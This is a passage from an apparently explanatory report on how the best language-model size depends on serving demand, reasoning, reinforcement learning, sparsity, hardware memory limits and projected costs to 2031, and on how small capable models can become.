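The bottom rows of the table are also less certain than the top ones. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality kept improving, but more slowly than expected from formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. The 20-billion-parameter model in the table would get about 810 tokens per parameter, so it would probably need more data than the table shows.

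Developers have to choose a model's size before they know how much people will use it. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) calls scaling laws that depend on future usage impractical. It instead adds architectural features to the scaling law, since models of the same size can run at different speeds.

### Why leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024

According to Erdil, the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded providers' expectations. Once serving became a large part of their costs, overtraining smaller models made more sense. Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then trained a Llama 3 model of the same size on 15 trillion. That Llama 3 model got about 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times Chinchilla's ratio.

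Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's also favoured smaller models, but developers could switch only once. Hoffmann's paper came out a year before GPT-4, so the jump in demand is a more obvious reason for models to shrink after GPT-4.

Erdil also points to distillation and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic used it to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. Distillation lowers the size needed for a given quality, but someone still has to train the larger model. Developers can therefore serve most requests with a smaller model and still have a reason to keep building very large ones.

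Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model generates, has a less clear effect. Erdil sees it as another reason for smaller models, because developers can spend extra compute on making better training tokens instead of adding parameters. But generating those tokens also adds to the compute needed for overtraining. If each token takes g operations to generate, then generating D tokens and training a model with N parameters on them takes (6N + g)D operations, so a large g favours a bigger model that needs fewer tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, which also favours a larger model for a given amount of training compute. Synthetic data therefore probably reduces the size needed for a given quality only when it takes little compute to generate or developers can reuse it across many models.

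OpenAI and Anthropic haven't explained why their models shrank, so we can't say how much each cause contributed. Erdil doubted that models would keep shrinking, partly because he thought demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again.

### Reasoning tokens favour small models only up to a point

A model that reasons at length generates many more tokens per request, which at first sight makes a small model more attractive. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied a related technique in which a model makes several separate attempts at a problem. They gave each model the same computation per problem, so smaller models got more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is:

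1 − (1 − p)^k

In a study of 106 models, the best ones were much smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla's recipe would suggest. In one comparison with equal training compute, a 37-million-parameter model got about 27 attempts at each problem and a 455-million-parameter model got about two. On a test of predicting missing words, the small model succeeded 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%. Overtrained models won on all eight tasks and kept their advantage after fine-tuning, though the best degree of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

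However, every model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the winning scores were below 2%. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. That suits code that a program can test but is less useful for a legal letter, where someone would have to find the good answer among 27 attempts.

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion by counting memory reads as well as arithmetic. As a model reasons, it keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, and rereads it for each new token. A small model's cache is large relative to the model. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needs a 3.5-gigabyte cache for 32,000 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter version, with over 50 times as many parameters, needs only 8 gigabytes. Long reasoning therefore removes much of the small model's cost advantage.

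With these costs included, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions on competition mathematics for the same resources, even where accuracy was low. Sadhukhan's team concluded that developers should increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before lengthening the model's reasoning. In another family of models, the threshold was about 7 billion. Both figures may fall, because newer designs make the cache smaller. DeepSeek says V4-Pro's cache for very long texts is 10% of the size of V3.2's (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*).

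The two studies are compatible. Extra tokens favour smaller models as long as the model is capable enough to use them and attention takes little compute. Erdil adds that small models may lose track of long texts or miss complex patterns, so a larger model should gain more as the budget per request grows.

### Reinforcement learning can favour larger models

Developers now spend far more compute on reinforcement learning than they used to. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that it grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. In experiments that took over 400,000 hours of chip time, they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

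R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting score and R_max is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and b controls how steeply the curve rises. A model close to its ceiling gains little from more training. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a substantially higher ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. This result favours larger models when the training budget is large, although the two models differed in design as well as size.

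With a small compute budget, the advantage can reverse. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They point out that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts and updates. They found that the best way to divide the budget depended on the model's size, the scoring method and the test used to judge the result. Learned scoring models also used a noticeable part of the budget.

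*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, among models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned more efficiently, but the gains tapered off. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best size follows a power law in training compute. Overall, the best model size for reinforcement learning seems to increase with the compute available.

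### Sparsity raises total size and lowers active size

Choosing the best size for a sparse model means choosing both its total parameters and how many are active for each token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, while keeping training compute fixed. As sparsity rose, the best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones. The additional parameters let the model store more, and the lower compute per token allowed training on more data. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance between sparse models, while active parameters alone explained 64%.

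Sparse models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks. Writing out their reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters, so reasoning tokens may make up for some of the computation that sparsity removes.

If only the amount of computation mattered, developers would make models as sparse as possible. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon confirmed this for sparsity up to about 67x, the limit of their data. But chips also spend time moving data between experts. In one example with four machines and five days, designs sparser than about 25x could not finish the planned training in time. The best design for that cluster was less sparse than the theoretical optimum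 and reached a slightly lower loss. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are also well below 67x, at 33x and 27x, though their developers had very different clusters.

### Cost per task and the case of GPT-5.5

Users want finished tasks, and a larger model may need fewer tokens to finish one. If a user repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

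cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a small model costs $15 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. Each success then costs 50 cents on average. A larger model costs $30 per million tokens, but uses 12,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Its average cost per success is 45 cents, which is lower than the small model's even though each token costs twice as much.

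Kan and colleagues argue that cost per task determines prices. They say Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but uses fewer tokens, which cancels much of the difference. To cancel all of it at the same success rate, Mythos would have to use at most a fifth as many tokens as Opus.

GPT-5.5 is a useful test because it was probably larger than GPT-5.4 and its list price was exactly double, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI says that it often produces better results with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, checked the effect on bills using request logs from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Summerville compared users who had mainly used GPT-5.4 before the launch and then switched to GPT-5.5:

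| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Change in average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

This is the source of the widely reported rise of 49% to 92%. It measures cost per million tokens, counting prompts and answers together, so it can't show whether users needed fewer requests to finish a job. It covers only three days before the launch and four days after, and users may have given the new model different work.

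Summerville attributes the smaller increases for long prompts to shorter answers, but shorter answers can explain only a little of the difference. At GPT-5.4's average cost, a request with a 128,000-token prompt cost about nine cents, and the median answer of 215 tokens made up about a third of a cent of that. Bigger discounts for repeated prompt text may explain more, as may a drop in the number of very long answers, which might not change the median.

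A fixed set of tasks gives a better idea of cost per task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports that the cost of running the testing company Artificial Analysis's benchmarks rose only 20%. Since the price per token doubled, this implies that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. A user who repeats failed tasks would break even if the success rate rose by a fifth, for example from 60% to 72%. GPT-5.5 may therefore be cheaper for difficult work where GPT-5.4 often failed, but it is almost certainly more expensive for simple jobs that GPT-5.4 already did reliably.

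### Why the best size keeps changing

In the worked example, higher demand alone reduced the best model size from 70 billion to 20 billion parameters at the same quality. The supply of training data can limit how small the model can be. A 15-billion-parameter model would need about 76 trillion tokens to match the others in the table, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A developer without that much good text would have to choose a larger model, even if it cost more to run.

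If better hardware makes training and serving cheaper by the same proportion, the cheapest size for a fixed quality stays the same, because every total in the table falls by that proportion. If serving gets cheaper faster than training, larger models become more attractive. Better hardware also lets developers aim for higher quality, which usually means a larger model. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the best size for training alone grows as training compute to the power 0.51, so ten times the compute supports a model about 3.3 times as large.

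Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the training-only recipe would have made models about 2.3 times larger every year, much faster than the largest models have grown since GPT-4. But the formula sets no maximum size, so the cheapest size for the quality customers want can keep rising as long as budgets grow and customers will pay for better models.

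## How large a model can hardware serve, and at what price?

Scaling laws set no maximum size, but a model has to fit in memory and generate text fast enough to be useful. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, calculated in 2026 that one current server rack can run a 10-trillion-parameter model for about $12.50 per million output tokens. He projects models of 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031, at prices customers might well pay. In late 2024, Erdil had estimated that serving a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, and better chips explain only part of the difference between that estimate and Nesov's.

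### Why memory is the main limit

AI chips keep a model's parameters, or weights, in stacks of fast memory next to the processor. Each time the model generates the next piece of an answer, the chips have to reread the weights. If they handled one request at a time, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory. Providers therefore process requests in batches, so that each reading of the weights serves many requests.

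The KV cache limits how many requests fit in a batch. For every token in a request, each layer of the model stores a "key", which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information they take from it. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each made up of 128 numbers:

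126 × (8 + 8) × 128 ≈ 258,000 numbers per token

At one byte per number, a request with a million tokens would need a cache of about 260 gigabytes. The chips also have to reread that cache at each step, and a second long request would need its own.

The weights and caches have to fit in the memory of a group of chips with very fast links between them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may need experts stored on any of the chips, so the chips exchange data at every layer. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, common in 2024, has about 1.1 terabytes (TB) of fast memory. Nvidia lists 13.4 TB for its 72-chip GB200 rack and 20 TB for the newer GB300 rack.

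DeepSeek has described serving its V3 model on 320 chips in 40 separate servers, and a critic of Nesov's argument took this as evidence that the size of a linked group matters little. Nesov replied that his limits are soft, but that slower links between groups add a delay at every layer, which he doubts providers would accept for the largest models.

### A 10-trillion-parameter model on one rack

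Nesov's example runs on a GB300 rack. Its hardware figures match published specifications, while the rest are his assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rack memory | About 20 TB | Nvidia specification |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 8 TB per second | Nvidia specification |
| Arithmetic per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Published chip comparison |
| Total and active parameters | 10 trillion and 1.3 trillion | Nesov's assumption |
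| Memory per parameter | 1 byte | Nesov's assumption |
| KV cache per token | 230 kilobytes | Nesov's assumption |
| Average request length | 500,000 tokens | Nesov's assumption |
| Tokens generated per pass | 3 | Nesov's assumption |
| Share of peak arithmetic used | 60% | Nesov's assumption |
| Share of peak bandwidth used | 70% | Nesov's assumption |
| Rental price | $3.30 per chip-hour | Nesov's assumption |

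The arithmetic figure comes from the cloud provider Verda. Nesov bases the rental price on multi-year contracts from late 2025.

Input tokens are the simpler case. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so arithmetic sets the cost. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, and a million tokens take:

2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip working at 60% of its peak speed needs about 0.24 hours for this, which costs $0.79.

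Memory bandwidth sets the cost of output tokens. The weights take up 10 TB, about half the rack's memory, leaving roughly 10 TB for caches. A request of average length has 500,000 tokens and needs 230 KB of cache for each, or 115 GB in total, so 87 requests fit at once. On every pass the chips read all the weights and all the caches. Each request therefore accounts for its own 115 GB of cache plus 1/87 of the weights, which is another 115 GB.

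Nesov assumes that the model generates three tokens per pass, because it guesses a few tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses. A million tokens then take about 333,000 passes:

333,000 × 230 gigabytes ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes

At 70% of peak bandwidth, one chip would take 3.8 hours to read this much data, which would cost about $12.50. Each user would get around 60 tokens per second.

These costs cover only chip time and assume that the provider can keep the rack full. With half as many requests, each would bear twice as much of the cost of the weights, and the output cost would rise to about $19. Nesov reports that the three-year rental price has since risen to $3.96 per chip-hour, which would raise the costs with a full rack to about $0.95 for input and $15 for output.

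The size of the KV cache is the least certain assumption. Nesov estimates it with a rule of thumb, 0.2 bytes times the square root of the number of active parameters. By his figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro needs only a tenth of that, though he suspects DeepSeek gave up some quality to make the cache so small. With an equally compact cache, the rack could hold about ten times as many requests, and the output cost would fall until arithmetic became the limit. Shorter requests would have a similar effect.

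Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a model of this shape. Its list prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so his cost estimates would imply gross margins of 92% on input and 75% on output. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, and Li's estimate for Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class, was only 3.5 trillion parameters.

### How much larger could models get?

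A model too large for one rack can run as a pipeline. The first rack holds the first layers, the second rack holds the next ones, and each request passes through all of them in turn. Every extra rack adds memory but also adds a delay. Suppose a chip takes time T to read its entire memory, and weights fill half of it. With N racks, one pass takes about:

(N + 1) × T/2

Nesov sets a limit of 37.5 milliseconds per pass, which gives at most 80 tokens per second at three tokens per pass. A GB300 chip takes 36 milliseconds to read its memory, so only a single rack meets the limit. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip also holds 288 gigabytes but reads 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. It can read its memory in 13 milliseconds, and a pipeline of four racks is fast enough.

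Faster memory thus raises the maximum model size even when memory per rack stays the same. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of memory, about the same as a GB300 rack. If each parameter takes half a byte and weights fill half the memory, a system can hold one parameter per byte of memory. Four Rubin racks could then hold 83 trillion parameters, compared with about 20 trillion for a single GB300 rack.

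Nesov compares these limits with the model size each year's training compute would support. He assumes 8x sparsity until 2027 and 30x from 2028, three months of pretraining, and 200 trillion tokens of unique training data.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most the hardware can serve | Training tokens wanted, relative to unique supply | Main limit on size |
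|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 trillion wanted | 4.2 trillion wanted | 1.3 trillion | 0.3x | Memory |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion | 0.6x | Training compute |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion | 0.8x | Training compute |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion | 1.75x | Training compute |
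| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | 4.5x | Training compute |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion | 9x | Training compute |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion | 10x | Training compute |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | At least 2,900 trillion | 15x | Training compute |

Memory was the tightest limit in 2024, when a model of the ideal size for its training budget would have needed more than three times what the available servers could hold. This may be another reason leading models were small that year. Memory still matters in 2027, because a model with 30x sparsity would need 96 trillion parameters, more than four Rubin racks can hold.

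Training data runs short from 2027 onwards, but in Nesov's method the shortage makes models larger. With unlimited data, the best use of the 2028 training budget would be a model with 3.7 trillion active parameters trained on 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the number of unique tokens available. Under Nesov's rule, the developer instead repeats the data √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times and makes the model larger by the same factor. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters, or about 240 trillion in total at 30x sparsity. The number of active parameters therefore grows as training compute to the power 0.75, instead of the usual 0.5.

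The projected costs grow much more slowly than the models:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| KV cache per token | 230 kilobytes | 560 kilobytes | 1,400 kilobytes |
| Cost per million input tokens | $0.79 | $2.50 | $12.30 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $12.50 | $46 | $67 |

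Between 2026 and 2031, active parameters rise 37-fold, but the output cost rises only about fivefold. This is because the cache grows with the square root of active parameters, making it only about six times larger, and because each dollar buys more memory bandwidth. Input costs rise about sixteenfold because they depend directly on active parameters. Total parameters affect cost much less, as long as they fit in memory, because all requests in a batch share each read of the weights.

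### Why Erdil's estimate was so much higher

Erdil imagined GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters, and thought providers could serve it at 10 to 20 tokens per second. Erdil's reference hardware was the H200 at $3 an hour. Nesov's 2028 model is more than twice as large, but its output costs about one sixty-fifth as much.

Arithmetic accounts for very little of Erdil's $3,000 per million tokens. With 8x sparsity, the scaled-up GPT-4 would have about 12.5 trillion active parameters, and generating a million tokens would take about $17 of H200 time at 60% of peak arithmetic throughput. The rest of the cost must come from chips waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

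To separate the causes, we can apply Nesov's method to Erdil's model on today's GB300 racks. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 100 TB, about half the memory of ten racks. The other half holds around 300 requests of 500,000 tokens each. Each rack processes only a tenth of those requests at a time, so each read of the weights serves about 30 requests. Output then costs about $200 per million tokens, at roughly 11 tokens per second.

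That is one-fifteenth of Erdil's price at about the speed Erdil expected. GB300 chips offer only about 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as H200s did in Erdil's calculation. The remaining factor of ten must come mainly from batching, faster links and the assumption of three tokens per pass. If Erdil assumed one token per pass, the difference in tokens per pass would account for a factor of three. Erdil took the price from an internal Epoch AI model and didn't list its settings, so we can't calculate each factor's share more exactly.

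The remaining drop from $200 to $46 depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Nesov's 2028 system has 110 TB of memory per rack and about twice the bandwidth per dollar of a GB300. Four of these racks can hold the whole model, so each read of the weights serves more requests. Higher sparsity also lowers the price, because Nesov's model has fewer active parameters than Erdil's despite being larger in total.

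### Scarce data and uncertain gains from sparsity

The data calculation is weaker than the memory calculation. Nesov assumes an even split between repeating data and enlarging the model, but he says the study behind this rule only vaguely suggests it. He considers the rule plausible for up to four or five repetitions, and his 2031 model would train on the same data almost four times. A critic responded that leading companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens if they count images, video and the code they collect from users. More data would make the best model smaller for the same training compute.

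The same critic pointed to a newer scaling law, Farseer, in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. That would also favour smaller models, though it would make the data shortage worse. Nesov replied that the Farseer paper extrapolates a great deal from small experiments. He expects the ratio to stay fairly stable, but says this is only his prior expectation.

Sparsity affects the headline sizes even more. Nesov estimates that 8x sparsity gives the same benefit as training a model without experts on about three times as much compute, and 30x sparsity the same as about six times as much. But sparser models also need more data, and he concedes that high sparsity helps less when data is scarce. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparse models did worse at reading comprehension, which is another reason for doubt.

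If developers stayed at 8x sparsity, Nesov's rules would give a 2028 model of about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion, and a 2031 model of about 450 trillion instead of 1.4 quadrillion. Active parameters would be slightly higher, at about 9.4 trillion in 2028 and 57 trillion in 2031, so the models would cost at least as much to run despite being less than a third of the size. The 240-trillion figure therefore depends much more on the sparsity assumption than the forecast of active parameters does.

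### Late hardware

Nesov's 2028 costs assume Nvidia's Kyber rack, which would link 144 Rubin Ultra chips. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because a central circuit board was too hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) adds that Nvidia had dropped a fallback design made from two current racks after cloud companies objected to it. A larger system linking eight racks with optical connections also looked likely to be late or scarce.

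SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies and kept one with two dies and about half the performance, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The Decoder, too, reported that Nvidia had scrapped the more powerful chip. Nesov assumed four dies per chip, which gives his Kyber rack 110 TB of memory. With two dies and the same memory per die, the rack would have about 55 TB.

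Nvidia denied the reported delay, and *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said it was unlikely to change the company's chip roadmap. In November Nvidia announced that its Rubin racks had shipped and that its roadmap was on track. Rubin Ultra is still scheduled for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). But Rubin Ultra chips could arrive on time in the existing rack design even if the Kyber rack is late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) describes the existing design as the largest that Nvidia has a proven way to build for these chips.

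For the largest models, the rack matters more than the chip. By Nesov's figures, a current-style rack of 72 two-die Rubin Ultra chips would have about 28 TB of memory. Four such racks could serve a model of at most about 110 trillion parameters, less than half the size of his 2028 model.

Nesov replies that other hardware could fill the gap. He estimates that Google's TPU 8i system will have 295 TB of memory per linked group, and Google should finish installing it in large numbers in 2027. He also expects suitable systems from Amazon or AMD by the end of 2028. At worst, he thinks, developers would make the 2028 model less sparse and keep a similar number of active parameters, so its running cost would change little.

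Nesov's limits assume that companies can install enough of a new system within about a year of its release. But he had noted earlier that Nvidia's GB200 rack, released in 2024, reached gigawatt scale only in 2026. With a similar lag, a Kyber rack released in 2028 would not support a widely used model until about 2030, though a company could offer a model to a small number of customers sooner.

### Power and customers' budgets

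Training compute is the main limit in most years of Nesov's projection, and it depends on electricity. His 2026 model uses 300 megawatts for three months of pretraining, while the 2028 model uses 3 gigawatts and the 2031 model 11 gigawatts. At his rental price of $15.6 billion per gigawatt-year, the 2031 run would cost about $43 billion. If power shortages kept training at 3 gigawatts, the same rules would give a model of about 540 trillion parameters on 2031 chips, well under half the size he projects.

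Nesov had warned that, on the existing trend, a leading training system might cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, which companies could hardly afford without enormous commercial success. His later projection has growth slowing, with training compute increasing about 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 but only 11-fold over the following three years. Even this slower growth requires a single AI company to have 40 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2030, up from 3 or 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

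Developers also need customers who will pay for such models. Erdil guessed that most customers could not afford a 100-trillion-parameter model, because it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person. They would get better value from a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning, although Erdil called this speculation.

The argument is much weaker at Nesov's prices. He calculates that a provider would have to charge about $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens to earn a 70% gross margin on the 2028 model. That output price is 40% more than OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. In a long software task that uses a million tokens, of which 20,000 are output, the output alone would cost $60 at Erdil's price. At Nesov's prices, the whole task would cost roughly $3.40 to $5.20, assuming 80% to 95% of the input is repeated text, which providers bill at a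 tenth of the normal price.

A customer who can afford the largest model may still prefer a smaller one. Nesov expects overtrained and distilled models to serve the cheaper end of the market, and sees no technical or economic reason for providers to hold back the largest ones. He guesses that the 2028 model will improve on the 2026 model about as much as Mythos 5 improves on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For routine work that the 2026 model already does reliably, that improvement would be worth little, and the older model would cost about a quarter as much to run.

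## How small can a capable model become?

Customers who are happy with today's quality may soon be able to use smaller models, because developers keep getting the same test scores from smaller models. One well-known estimate is that the required size halves about every 3.3 months. The size needed for most real work probably falls more slowly than that, and tests of factual recall show no clear sign of this halving.

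### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured a model's "capability density" by comparing its size with that of a reference model that would get the same test scores:

density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

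The team trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law that uses model size and training data to predict loss on the test answers. It then used stronger existing models to fit an S-shaped curve linking loss to test scores. By working backwards through both steps, the team can convert any score into the size of reference model predicted to achieve it.

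Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open-weight models without post-training, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Density rose from under 0.1 for the first Llama model, released in February 2023, to about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B in 2024. The highest densities roughly followed an exponential trend:

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

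Here ρ_max is the highest density so far, t is the number of days since the first Llama model, and A and B are fitted constants. A is about 0.007, so density doubles every ln(2)/0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

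At the original rate, the size needed to match a 70-billion-parameter model after m months would be:

70 billion ÷ 2^(m/3.3)

This gives 5.6 billion parameters after one year, 450 million after two and 36 million after three. The last figure is less than a third of GPT-1's size, so the trend seems very unlikely to continue that long. The rate is more realistic over a few months. About four months after Mistral 7B came out, MiniCPM's 2.4-billion-parameter model roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters.

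### Problems with the estimate

Some of the apparent progress may come from benchmark contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many developers add fine-tuning data during pretraining, which can contaminate the results, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. They left the correction for future work, so the study doesn't show how much of the trend is real. Fitting the line only to the highest densities makes the problem worse, because models with inflated scores are more likely to be among them.

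The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the reference models the team trained for its scaling law. A density of 3 for Gemma-2-9B implies a reference model of about 27 billion parameters, over 30 times larger than any of them.

Density also excludes the compute used in training. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data, noting that the first Llama model had 1.4 trillion training tokens and Llama 3 had 15 trillion. Part of the densing law therefore results from overtraining. The measure also excludes the extra reasoning tokens that a small model may need to match a larger one.

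### Skills may shrink faster than facts

Li argues that better training can keep reducing the space a model needs for skills, such as a general method for adding numbers, but not the space it needs for facts. For example, even if a model can narrow a museum's founding year to a 500-year range, storing the exact year still takes log₂(500) ≈ 9 bits.

To test this, Li checked whether newer open-weight models answer more obscure factual questions than older ones of the same size:

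score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

N is the number of parameters, and β₂ is the monthly change in score at a fixed size. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to the score, so if density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month.

The first version of the study covered 96 models with known release dates and found a change of −0.10 points a month, with a 95% range of −0.31 to +0.08. The revised version covered 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found a change of +0.13 points a month, with a range of −0.04 to +0.33. Neither trend is distinguishable from zero, and both are far below 1.3.

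Benjamin and Lawrence, who found the scoring error in Li's first version, upheld this result. They allowed for differences between companies and model families, left out reasoning versions and tried both scoring rules, and the trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They disagreed with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, since the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

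Li's result also leaves open the possibility that the number of parameters needed to recall the same facts could still fall. At the upper end of the revised range, a model could match the recall of a model twice its size released about 14 months earlier. That would be much slower than the densing law, but the reductions would add up over several years.

Li also compared other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

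| Test | Models compared | Gain at a fixed size, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 10 |
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 7 |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.4 |

Models of the same size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Contamination could explain some of the gains, and the SimpleQA sample is small, with only ten models, but the pattern fits Li's argument.

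Newer small models show the same imbalance. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched versions of GPT-5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. On agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, Qwen scored 55 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46. But on a test of how well models know facts and avoid false answers, Qwen scored −42 and Gemma −45, while GPT-5 scored −10.

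If the number of parameters needed for skills shrinks but the number needed for facts doesn't, the facts set a minimum size. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model uses 60 billion parameters for skills and language and 40 billion for facts, although real models don't divide so neatly. If the number needed for skills and language halves every year, the model could shrink to 70 billion parameters after one year and 55 billion after two, but it could never go below 40 billion without losing facts.

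### How far can search replace stored facts?

A small model can get around this minimum by looking things up. Search works best when the question makes clear what to look for, such as the year a named museum opened. Li cites earlier research in which retrieval found less popular facts that models could not recall.

Search is less useful when a model can't detect gaps in its knowledge. A coding assistant that has never learned about a flaw in a software library may not search for it. A model also needs enough background knowledge to choose good search terms and identify unreliable pages. Each search takes time, and the pages it returns fill up the KV cache, which is a particular problem on a small device.

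Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for search. In Li's 30 comparisons, turning on reasoning raised factual scores by only 2.3 points on average and didn't help on the most obscure questions. Li tested what models recall without search, so the results don't show how many parameters search could save. The savings are probably large for an assistant that answers questions from a company's manuals, and much smaller for one that has to make unexpected connections between fields.

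### The lag on one graphics card

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for frontier performance to reach a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025 it found a lag of roughly 6 to 12 months, depending on the test:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

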